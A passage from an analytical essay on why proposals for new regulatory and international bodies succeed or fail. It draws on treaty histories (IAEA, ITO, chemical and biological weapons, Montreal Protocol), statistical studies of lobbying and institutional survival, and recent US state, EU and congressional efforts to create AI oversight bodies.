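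The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections grew out of a clause that few delegates took seriously. At the 1956 conference Thailand, apparently prompted by the Americans, proposed letting the agency apply safeguards to any of a state's nuclear activities at that state's request. Some delegates thought this naive because they believed no sensible government would ask. The late-night drafting committee did not bother to say who would pay. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons agreed to accept inspection of all their nuclear material, and the Thai clause became a legal basis for it. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The agency's board responded in 1997 with a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places, though only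 in states that accept it.

The IAEA began as a shallow body and deepened, but it needed new bargains to do so, and the superpowers wanted those bargains because they shared an interest in keeping the bomb from other countries. If they had disagreed about that, the Thai clause would probably have mattered little. Weak inspection in the early years also did less harm because few countries were then close to building a bomb. An agency for a technology that spreads faster might not have as long to strengthen its inspections.

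The bargain over seats has been much harder to adjust. Some negotiators understood that one of the three elected seats not tied to any region would go to Africa and the Middle East, but nobody wrote this down and not every government felt bound by it. Morocco, the region's candidate, lost at the first election in 1957. In 1961 the members agreed to add two seats and guarantee the region three elected places, but at the same conference they again failed to elect an African country. Britain then proposed inviting two African states to sit on the board without a vote, which a few members called "second-class membership". The extra seats became available in 1963.

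Mayhew follows the dispute through a second expansion in 1973 and a third that members approved in 1999. The 1999 amendment is still not in force in 2026, because two-thirds of the members must first ratify it. A region that consents in return for an informal promise of seats can wait a very long time to get them.

### A trade charter with too many exceptions

American officials also wanted a permanent organisation for world trade after the war. Nineteenth-century free traders had expected governments to cut tariffs out of enlightened self-interest, but by 1945, as Toye explains, supporters of freer trade mostly assumed that it needed international rules to stop countries from free riding. More than fifty countries signed a charter for an International Trade Organization (ITO) in Havana in 1948. The charter covered tariffs, employment, labour standards, foreign investment, cartels and agreements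 on commodities such as wheat.

The negotiators had won that many signatures by allowing many exceptions. Poorer countries wanted room to protect new industries, and governments short of dollars wanted to keep their limits on imports. These were reasonable requests from countries that the war had left much weaker than the United States, but granting them weakened support for the agreement in Washington.

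William Diebold's *The End of the ITO* (1952), which Toye calls a classic contemporary analysis, described two groups of American opponents. Protectionists opposed the charter because it would expose them to imports. The others, whom Diebold called perfectionists, were business groups that favoured open trade but thought the charter so compromised that it would do more to legalise trade barriers than to remove them. They had a point, since the United States might have kept to the rules while its partners used the exceptions, but the exceptions had persuaded those partners to sign.

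Suppose, as an illustration, that 30 of 100 legislators are protectionists who oppose any charter, 45 would accept any charter, and 25 are perfectionists who would accept only a strict one. A strict charter would get 70 votes, and a loose one would get 45. If foreign governments will sign only the loose version, no charter can pass both at home and abroad. In Putnam's two-level game, this means that the win-sets, the ranges of agreements each side would ratify, do not overlap. Concessions to the protectionists would not have helped the sponsors keep the perfectionists.

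Truman sent the ITO charter to Congress in 1949 but withdrew it in the face of opposition, so nobody knows how a vote would have gone. *The United States, the ITO, and the WTO* (Eichengreen and Odell, 1996) compares the charter with the World Trade Organization, which Congress accepted in the 1990s. It attributes the different outcomes to the alternatives the United States had, how closely its negotiators followed the wishes of those they represented, and how much effort the president spent on winning support. This explanation is consistent with the opponents Diebold describes, since negotiators who had stayed closer to business opinion would have lost the support of fewer perfectionists. But it also implies that Truman, who was occupied with other treaties and the Cold War, was partly to blame.

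The alternative in 1949 was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 countries had negotiated in 1947 as a temporary deal until the ITO was ready. It consisted mainly of tariff cuts and a few rules to protect them. Governments applied it provisionally and could keep older laws that conflicted with parts of it. Truman accepted it under powers Congress had already given him to cut tariffs, so the protectionists and perfectionists never got a vote on it. Once it was working, it gave American exporters many of the benefits they might have hoped to get from the ITO.

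GATT probably survived more because it needed no new vote than because its scope was modest. An equally modest proposal failed in the mid-1950s, when the Eisenhower administration asked Congress to approve a small organisation to run GATT. Time's *The Fight Over GATT* describes the plan stalled in committees in both chambers, with neither party pushing it. Opponents called it socialism, compared it to the ITO and warned that foreigners would gain power over American tariffs. Time thought the comparison with the ITO was wrong, and the new body would indeed have done far less.

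Security interests at first favoured trade cooperation. According to Huempfer, American business leaders broadly agreed on freer trade after the war because they saw Western Europe's recovery as essential to holding off the Soviet Union. That agreement broke down in the mid-1950s as the threat and Europe's shortage of dollars both eased. This helps to explain why the second proposal stalled, but it makes the ITO's failure more puzzling, because the charter ran into trouble while business opinion still fairly favoured trade. Protectionists alone would have struggled to stop it, which is a reason to think the opposition of Diebold's perfectionists mattered too.

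### Inspecting chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and created an organisation in The Hague that inspects chemical plants. Ordinary companies had to let inspectors in because the same substances can go into pesticides and nerve gas. The American chemical industry nonetheless supported the treaty unconditionally after taking part in the negotiations to protect its interests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism*.

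Conservatives led the opposition. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* argued that the treaty was unverifiable, unenforceable and a burden to business. It also attacked the treaty's promise of cooperation on peaceful chemistry, comparing it to Atoms for Peace, which had helped spread nuclear reactors. It suggested that the industry's trade association hoped for new sales to countries such as Iran. Its strongest argument was that the governments most likely to use poison gas were the least likely to join or to declare what they had.

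The American chemical industry had a commercial reason to support the Chemical Weapons Convention beyond any new sales. Members would restrict trade in some chemicals with countries that stayed out, and enough states had ratified the treaty for it to take effect on 29 April 1997 whatever the Senate did. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Arms Pact* warned that without ratification the United States would have no seat on the executive council and no Americans among the inspectors. Rejecting the treaty would therefore not have preserved the status quo for American companies, which would have faced the trade restrictions as outsiders.

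The administration still had to make concessions to win the votes. Clinton's *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) described the resolution of approval as one of "unusual breadth and scope", written by the Senate and the administration together over several months. Its conditions required a judge's warrant before inspectors could enter a plant whose owner refused them entry, and barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. Clinton also agreed to fold the government's separate arms control agency into the State Department. Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had long wanted this, and though he opposed the treaty to the end, he let it come to a vote. The Senate approved it on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than needed (Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Ratifies CWC* (1997)).

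The merger of the arms control agency did not weaken the new body in The Hague, but the rule on samples did, because inspectors who found something suspicious in the United States would have to rely on American laboratories to confirm it. Congress went further the next year and let the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security. Every other member could then argue that it should have the same privilege.

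### Why the biological protocol failed

The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add them. Under the protocol, companies and laboratories would declare facilities that could make biological weapons, inspectors would routinely visit some of those facilities, and a state that suspected another of cheating could ask for an investigation.

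The American drug industry was willing to accept some inspection. Its trade association had joined other chemical manufacturers in asking the Senate to approve the chemical treaty, and it accepted the declarations and investigations in the biological protocol. But it objected to the protocol's routine visits because they might expose trade secrets. A drug company's most valuable possession may be a strain of microbe or the conditions for growing it, and an inspector can learn a lot about both by looking around. A badly handled trial visit to a Pfizer plant in 1994, which the State Department had coordinated, probably strengthened the industry's objections. The Federation of American Scientists, which supported the protocol, thought the visits essential.

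On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the conference in Geneva that the United States rejected the protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* reports that the talks then collapsed. The negotiators had agreed to decide by consensus, so any one of the 56 participating countries could block the text. NTI, a think tank on weapons of mass destruction, says that a review by the new Bush administration had found 37 serious problems in the text.

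The US government gave the protection of drug and biotechnology companies' intellectual property as one reason for rejecting the protocol, according to an official statement reproduced by USINFO (2001), a US government news service. Its other reasons included risks to American biodefence programmes and to export controls. In a press conference also carried by USINFO (2001), Mahley denied that industry lobbying had decided the matter. He said that every agency in the government had weighed the protocol's security benefits against its drawbacks.

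An official would be unlikely to admit giving in to a lobby, so Mahley's denial is weak evidence by itself. But other evidence also suggests that security concerns mattered. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, one of which had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials with such projects to protect had their own reason to keep foreign inspectors out, whether or not Pfizer objected. Inspection also works less well for biological weapons than for chemical ones. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, while a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large stock within days in ordinary equipment, so an inspection that finds nothing is weaker evidence that a country has no weapons programme.

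The industry probably had more influence on the text than on the final decision. In the years before 2001 it had pressed for limits on what inspectors could see, and negotiators had partly agreed. American officials then complained that the protocol added nothing to their ability to catch cheats. As with the ITO, concessions that reduced one group's objections gave another group a stronger reason to reject the agreement.

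NTI reports that other participating countries considered the text flawed but a reasonable balance between catching cheats and protecting secrets. Pearson, Dando and Sims called the American decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments" in the subtitle of *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001). The other 55 countries could in principle have signed a treaty among themselves, as the members of the chemical convention were ready to do in 1997. But the consensus rule had given the United States a veto, and a regime without the country with the largest biotechnology industry would have left out much of what there was to inspect.

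### Ozone, from a promise to a ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard chemicals in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. In the 1970s scientists warned that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. States signed a convention on protecting the ozone layer in Vienna in 1985, but it set no limits on CFCs. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve production and use by the end of the century. The governments and the problem were the same, so the explanation for the new limits lies in what else changed between 1985 and 1987.

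According to Smith (1998), DuPont, the largest CFC producer, led the industry's opposition up to 1985, set up a group for the purpose and publicly denied that the science supported cuts. In a 1986 position statement, DuPont defended this by arguing that any damage would come slowly, that total CFC production was not growing, and that measurements had shown no lasting change in the ozone layer. Waiting for better evidence was a sensible policy if these claims were true, though DuPont also earned money in the meantime.

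By Smith's account, DuPont lobbied from 1986 for a quick and binding international agreement, with deeper cuts than governments had planned. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, think profit explains much of this. CFCs were earning less, and an international ban would create a market for substitutes that DuPont and a few others were well placed to supply. A ban in the United States alone would have been much worse for the company, because its foreign competitors could have kept selling CFCs cheaply. Once DuPont thought American regulation was likely, a treaty covering everyone became the better option.

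DuPont need not have been cynical for that explanation to hold. The discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica had alarmed the public, and Maxwell and Briscoe count its political effect, along with the threat of American regulation, among the causes. DuPont's next reversal also came soon after new scientific findings. In early March 1988 its chairman said the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic reductions. Three weeks later the company announced it would stop making CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reports that between the two statements, an international team had found ozone losses since 1969 of up to 3 per cent over populated parts of the northern hemisphere and 5 per cent or more in parts of the southern hemisphere.

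The chairman's statement is hard to reconcile with Smith's account of a company pressing for more aggressive cuts. Perhaps DuPont wanted a strong treaty that took effect slowly enough for it to build its new factories. Falkner (2005) asks whether corporations came to have a "pervasive, even hegemonic" influence over ozone policy. "Hegemonic" seems too strong on this evidence, since governments had already agreed to halve CFCs when the head of the largest producer still saw no need for dramatic action. But the treaty would have been much harder to negotiate if DuPont had kept up its earlier opposition, and harder to carry out without its CFC substitutes.

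### Paying the poorer countries

When the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, industrial countries made most of the world's CFCs, but India and China were expanding production and could have cancelled out the cuts by supplying everyone else. The negotiators used both penalties and rewards to get countries to join. Members could not import CFCs from countries outside the protocol, so a country that stayed out lost those export markets. Developing countries that used few CFCs got ten extra years to comply.

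India and China still refused to join. They argued, with some justice, that rich countries had caused the damage and owned the patents on the substitutes, and that poor countries should not have to pay twice. In London in 1990, the members created a fund to cover the extra costs of switching to the substitutes. It started with $160 million for three years and could rise to $240 million if the two countries joined, which both soon did.

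Rich countries had promised payments for later years, and there was the usual risk that they might not keep that promise. The 1990 amendment addressed this by stating that poorer countries' ability to meet their obligations would depend on receiving the money and technology. If the rich countries stopped paying, the poorer ones would have an excuse to stop cutting. Both sides therefore had a reason to continue without a court to enforce the deal.

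The ten-year delay did some harm, since CFC use grew in many of the countries that had it. But when the delay ended, those countries faced the same kind of limits as everyone else. The sponsors had conceded time and money but kept the substance of the rules. The negotiators of the biological protocol, by contrast, had tried to win consent by limiting what inspectors could do.

Ozone was also an easier problem than the others for reasons unrelated to bargaining skill. A handful of companies made most of the CFCs, and they had substitutes within reach. The US government expected the treaty to prevent so many skin cancers that the benefits to Americans alone would far exceed the costs, which fits Barrett's account of the protocol. No great power thought its security depended on CFCs, so nobody tested whether the trade limits and the fund could have won over a government that feared for its security.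 Both sides in the 1946 negotiations had that fear, and neither had asked for money.

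## Statistical studies of lobbying, agencies and treaties

Most proposals are not as famous as the Baruch Plan or the Montreal Protocol. To find out how proposals usually fare, researchers need a large set of cases that they did not pick for being interesting.

### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues chose organisations at random from the reports that lobbyists must file, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist at each organisation to name the last federal issue they had worked on, which produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from trade with China to payment rates for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for four years.

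| Change in policy | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 58 |
| Modest | 13 | 13 |
| Significant | 17 | 27 |

When policy did change, it usually changed a lot. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, left the limit on sulphur in petrol alone for years, then cut it by 90 per cent. Legislators have little time and seldom reopen a law to make a minor change. An industry that expects either no change or a large one has good reason to keep paying lobbyists even in years when policy stays the same.

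Baumgartner and colleagues grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a "side" and compared the sides' resources. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52 per cent of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won 47 per cent. Neither figure is distinguishable from chance. One reason is that a rich side tends to provoke a rich opponent. Sides also mix rich and poor members, as when telephone companies recruited consumer groups to help them fight a tax on phone calls. If two sides spend about the same, spending cannot predict which will win, even if either would lose if it stopped spending.

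Only 19 issues had very lopsided resources. Challengers had the advantage in 12 of these, and policy changed in five of those 12, or 42 per cent, almost exactly the rate for the whole sample. Defenders of the status quo had the advantage in the other seven and won six. Baumgartner and colleagues take these results as a sign that the wealthier side tends to win uneven fights, but the results for challengers hardly support that. Even the defenders' record could be luck, since a side with the average chance of keeping the status quo would win at least six of seven fights about 15 per cent of the time.

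In their statistical model, which allows for other influences, money matters somewhat more. Defenders of the status quo had a 76 per cent chance of success over two years if their financial position was poor relative to their opponents', and a 94 per cent chance if it was strong. For challengers, the chances were 17 and 32 per cent. After four years the advantage had faded for defenders and disappeared for challengers. The president mattered more than money. Defenders had an 88 per cent chance of keeping the status quo for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29 per cent chance if it was. Some of that gap may exist because presidents choose fights they expect to win.

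Wealth can matter in Washington even if a sample of attempted policy changes shows it having little effect, because the wealthy may already have most of what they want. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that existing policy already reflects earlier rounds of lobbying. At the time of the study, for example, banks earned money from student loans that the government guaranteed, so they only had to prevent change. Money may also have effects that a count of wins misses. Sunlight Foundation's *What it takes to be a major player in policymaking* (2014) cites research in which donations affected how much time legislators spent on an issue and which groups got access to them.

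### 1,779 survey questions

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, started from opinion polls instead of lobbyists. They used 1,779 questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in federal policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question they estimated support among people with middling incomes and among the "affluent", at the 90th percentile of income. They also counted powerful interest groups on each side and calculated

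ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

where F is the number of groups in favour, O is the number opposed, and a lukewarm group counts as half. The logarithms make the eleventh group on a side count for much less than the second.

They then estimated how often the government would adopt a proposal as one set of people became keener and the others stayed neutral.

| Whose support varies | Adopted if support is low | Adopted if support is high |
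|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | About 30% | About 30% |
| Affluent citizens | 18% | 45% |
| Interest groups | 16% | 47% |

Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence. These citizens still often get what they want, because the affluent often want the same thing.

Published critiques of the paper include Bashir (2015). An obvious objection is that the views of average and affluent citizens have a correlation of 0.78, so the result depends heavily on the questions where they differ. Chance alone probably does not explain the result, because the estimated effect of average citizens' views is 0.03, with a margin of error that reaches about 0.19, while the effect of affluent citizens' views is 0.76. But the margins of error are reliable only if the model and its correction for errors in measuring opinion are sound.

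The three influences together also explain only 7.4 per cent of the variation in outcomes, so a proposal's fate depends mostly on other factors or on the particulars of each case. The "affluent" had household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, so they were more like prosperous professionals than oligarchs. Gilens and Page reply that better measures would probably show the truly rich to be even more influential. That is plausible, but their evidence that the affluent and the truly rich think alike comes from 13 survey questions.

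The paper's summary also goes further than its results on a point that matters for public-interest campaigns. It says mass-based groups, such as unions and pensioners' associations, have little or no independent influence, but the estimates show they have a clear effect, a little over half the size of the business groups' effect. The average mass-based group had about as much influence as the average business group, but roughly twice as many business groups took part in each issue. Olson's theory about who manages to organise would predict this.

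### How both results can be true

Both teams found a strong bias towards the status quo. In Gilens and Page's data, changes that 80 per cent of the public favoured happened only 43 per cent of the time. Even strong support from both the affluent and interest groups raised the rate only to about 56 per cent.

Gilens and Page seem to disagree with Baumgartner and colleagues about interest groups. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that the positions of a few leading groups affect outcomes, while the total money on each side cancels out. This could explain the difference, but Baumgartner and colleagues also counted each side's allies on *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies and found no link with winning. Gilens and Page built their measure largely from the same *Fortune* lists.

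A better explanation is that Gilens and Page subtracted the groups on the other side, whereas that count did not. When Baumgartner and colleagues compared each side's resources with its opponents', they also found a modest effect. Sample size matters too. Interest groups' positions alone explain 2.8 per cent of the variation in Gilens and Page's outcomes, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.17. With 98 independent cases, a researcher would miss a real correlation that weak about six times in ten.

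Neither sample consists of proposals for new governance bodies. Most of the 98 issues concerned changes to existing programmes, and a new body that threatens a department's powers may be harder to establish than these figures suggest.

### How long American agencies last

*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) covers 423 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory commissions and research institutions. By the end of 1997, 250 of them, or 59 per cent, had ended. The median agency lasted ten years.

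Lewis argues that Congress insulates agencies from the president mainly when it disagrees with the current president or expects to disagree with later ones. In the 1930s Senator Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate waterways because, he said, "Transportation should be no political football." As president, he complained that transport policy was fragmented and asked for a single department.

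In Lewis's model, each feature of an agency's design multiplies its typical lifetime. Converted from his coefficients, the multipliers are:

| Feature | Typical lifetime multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Congress created it by law | 1.6 |
| It bypasses the president's normal budget review | 4.1 |
| Its leaders have fixed terms | 1.5 |
| The law limits how many leaders one party may have | 3.2 |
| A board or commission runs it | 0.5 |

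A board offers no protection by itself. Even with fixed terms, it lasts only about three-quarters as long as an ordinary agency, but with both fixed terms and party limits it lasts roughly two and a half times as long. The estimated effect of fixed terms is uncertain and could be close to zero. An agency that bypasses budget review has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving fifty years, compared with 20 per cent for others.

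Moe's theory of structural choice depends on agencies' insulation from political control lasting. Lewis confirms that it does, but doubts that the difficulty of repeal is the whole reason. An agency's risk of ending is 65 per cent higher when the president's party differs from the one that held the presidency when the agency was created. Limits on how many appointees can come from one party lengthen an agency's life, although they make it no harder to abolish. Lewis infers that insulated agencies survive because their policies stay close to what the middle of Congress wants. This is reasonable but untested, since he had no measure of the agencies' policies.

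The politics around an agency might also cause both its insulation and its long life. Lewis controlled for the agency's type of work and for whether different parties held Congress and the presidency when it was created, but such controls are never complete. He also counted mergers as endings. Supporters of drug enforcement, for instance, would have considered it a victory when the Drug Enforcement Administration replaced four smaller narcotics agencies.

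The results give sponsors some evidence that protections can lower an agency's yearly risk of abolition. They do not measure whether an agency does its job, so they cannot settle Moe's other claim, that such designs make agencies ineffective. They also cover a period before presidents began dismissing commissioners with fixed terms, as happened at the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 2025.

### What states put in their treaties

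The international equivalent of Lewis's list is a random sample of UN-registered treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security. In *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of a book on the project, Koremenos (2016) argues that states choose treaty clauses to fit the problem that makes cooperation difficult.

| Problem | Clauses the theory predicts |
|---|---|
| States gain by cheating | Outside arbitration and punishment |
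| States disagree over which standard to adopt | No central punishment, since nobody gains by cheating later |
| States cannot foresee how the deal will turn out | An end date, or a way to escape or withdraw |
| A few powerful states supply most of the resources | Extra votes or other privileges for them |
| Many states take part | A central body to coordinate them |

About half the agreements have a procedure for settling disputes, and just over half provide for monitoring. International organisations help monitor 63 per cent of disarmament agreements but under a quarter of other security agreements. Most agreements have an end date, including more than 80 per cent of economic agreements. This fits Fearon's argument that states haggle less over terms that will not bind them forever. Most agreements do not create a new intergovernmental body.

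Koremenos reports that tests on the sample confirm the theory. The tests depend on coders' judgments about which problem each treaty was meant to solve. Koremenos (2009) explains in *The Continent of International Law* that the coders relied on background research and subject expertise. A coder who knows that a treaty includes inspectors may be more likely to conclude that its members feared cheating.

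Koremenos uses some environmental agreements as examples of cases where every state would prefer to let the others do the work, so punishment should be useful. Yet formal punishment is much rarer in environmental agreements than in economic ones, almost half of which have it. Perhaps most environmental treaties deal with easier problems. Downs and his co-authors would suspect that states kept their commitments shallow enough not to need enforcement. It may also be that some governments refused enforcement where it was essential, so those treaties were never made and couldn't be included in the sample.

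### How international organisations end

*What kills international organisations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2021) followed 561 intergovernmental organisations created between 1815 and 2006. By 2016, 216 of them, or 39 per cent, no longer existed. Some had expired, merged or dissolved, and others had stopped operating. The data extend the standard list, Correlates of War's *Intergovernmental Organizations (v3)*, which runs to 2014. Neither dataset covers the past decade.

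Organisations were most likely to end in their first thirty years. Those with few members or without strong central structures were more vulnerable. Security organisations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones, such as standard-setting bodies. Endings also clustered around wars and depressions.

| Period | Organisations that ended | Share ending per decade | Non-technical | Technical |
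|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1913 | 1 | 3% | 4% | 0% |
| 1914–1923 | 16 | 35% | 46% | 11% |
| 1924–1928 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1929–1938 | 15 | 22% | 24% | 29% |
| 1939–1949 | 19 | 27% | 38% | 16% |

The numbers in each period are small, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni warns that useful organisations may attract more members, in which case size is more a sign of health than a cause of it. If size does help organisations survive, sponsors who start with a few willing states, as Gruber's argument suggests, are taking a risk, because a war or a change of government in one member could end an organisation that is both small and young. Admitting all states also has a drawback if it means accepting a treaty that requires little of them, since an organisation can last a long time because nobody minds what it does.

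### Proposals that leave no record

Like Lewis's list of agencies, the samples of treaties and international organisations cover only proposals that succeeded, so they leave out the International Trade Organization and Baruch's atomic authority.

The lobbying studies cover an earlier stage of the process, but they still miss some issues. Baumgartner and colleagues note that an issue with no chance at all would not have entered their sample, because no lobbyist would have been working on it. A Cato Institute review of their book highlights their related point that the concerns of the poor are largely missing from the congressional agenda. Starting from polls lets Gilens and Page include many ideas that Congress never took seriously. However, they cannot distinguish proposals that policymakers rejected from those they ignored, and their data omit ideas that no pollster thought worth asking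 about.

These gaps can hide the influence of money as well as the amount of blocking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 proposals would face rich opponents and 100 would face poor ones. Sponsors never start 80 of the proposals with rich opponents because they can see they would lose. They go ahead with the other 20 and with all 100 that face poor opponents.

| Opponents | Proposals | Attempted | Adopted | Adopted, of those attempted | Adopted, of all |
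|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 100 | 20 | 8 | 40% | 8% |
| Poor | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40% |

A researcher who studies only the 120 attempts will find that 60 per cent failed and that the opponents' wealth made no difference. Across all 200 proposals, 76 per cent failed, and those with rich opponents were one-fifth as likely to succeed as the rest.

Nobody knows how large the missing group is, and not every idea in it was good. Some sponsors give up because they find that their plan would not work, not because of opposition. A researcher could narrow this gap in the evidence by listing the recommendations of expert committees and official inquiries when they are published, before anyone knows which will attract a sponsor, and then following all of them.

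## Attempts to create national AI oversight bodies

Legislators have published several drafts of most AI oversight bills, so readers can see when a proposed regulator lost its powers or was dropped. Bargaining in Congress continues as of December 2026.

### California and New York

In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). It would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department and required developers to certify to the division, under penalty of perjury, that they were following the bill's safety rules.

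OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. Critics argued that fear of lawsuits would stop developers from releasing models openly, and OpenAI thought Congress should make such rules rather than California. Anthropic asked for changes instead. In August 2024 legislators removed the new division and the perjury penalty from the bill, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. They kept a nine-member board that would have updated the definition of which models the bill covered. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the other large developers still opposed it.

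Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out models by size and cost, when a smaller model in a sensitive setting might be more dangerous. Wiener had agreed to drop the regulator but still failed to win Newsom's consent, perhaps because the concessions didn't address that objection.

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that drew on advice from experts the governor had convened. Large developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and they cannot punish whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law may make developers disclose more, but it created no regulator and requires no outside audits, so it may not reveal whether those disclosures are true.

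In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to drop that ban, bring the text closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The deal weakened the rules for developers but added an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The office will collect disclosures and incident reports, make rules and charge developers for its costs.

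### An office inside the European Commission

In 2023 the European Parliament wanted the EU's new AI law to create an independent AI Office with its own legal personality. The EU instead put the office inside the European Commission, its executive. Late that year France, Germany and Italy, which had young AI companies to protect, argued that developers of general-purpose models should follow codes of conduct rather than binding rules. The AI Act of 2024 still imposed binding duties, with heavier ones for the most powerful models. The AI Office can demand information and test models, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

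Because the office is inside the Commission, it could start quickly and can rely on the Commission's lawyers and legal powers. But the Commission also wants European industry to grow and has to manage trade relations with the United States, so it has more reason than an independent body would to be lenient with developers.

By November 2025, industry pressure had set back the EU's AI Act more than it had set back the AI Office, which enforces part of the law. In July, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in the act. Their complaint was fair, because the technical standards that would tell them how to comply were late. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, by up to 16 months. National authorities enforce most of those rules. The proposal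 left the duties that the AI Office enforces largely unchanged, and it would have given the office more authority over products built on a developer's own models.

### Preemption with nothing in return

The United States has a national body that tests AI models, but Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Biden administration launched it in the Commerce Department as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Developers work with it voluntarily, and a future secretary could close it.

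People who want stronger oversight would like a statute to fix both problems. Many developers and their trade associations want preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws. Each side has something the other wants, but the first attempt at preemption included no trade. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee briefly accepted a five-year version with exemptions, then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Blackburn apparently objected to the terms rather than to preemption itself, since she later released her own framework, which would override at least some state AI laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

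President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. That is right, but federal pressure may still have had some effect. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

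Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia went on to beat a sitting state senator in the June primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5.

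### The trade in the June draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the proposed bargain. States could not regulate how companies build AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use them. In return, large developers would have to publish safety plans, disclose the risks of new models and hire licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems, and a developer that broke the rules could owe $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also put CAISI into law, with $100 million a year for three years.

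The audits and the freeze on state laws would have expired together unless Congress renewed them. Opponents of the audits would therefore have gained less from the expiry date than usual, because developers that blocked renewal would also have lost their protection from state laws. The Montreal Protocol's members tied payments to obligations in a similar way.

The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use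 the preemption clause to challenge other state laws in court.

That fear was reasonable, because readers disagreed about what the clause did. The Washington Examiner wrote that existing state laws on frontier AI would survive. The law firm DLA Piper thought the clause could override them, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Trahan's office said the draft would replace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

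### Eleven bills

A bill that covered research, schools, cybersecurity and AI safety would have gone to as many as eight House committees, any of which could have delayed it. The sponsors therefore split the draft into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House Science Committee approved its share in July, but by mid-September none had reached the floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow." He hoped for a hearing on the safety bill in November and thought the bills could be recombined for a vote in December.

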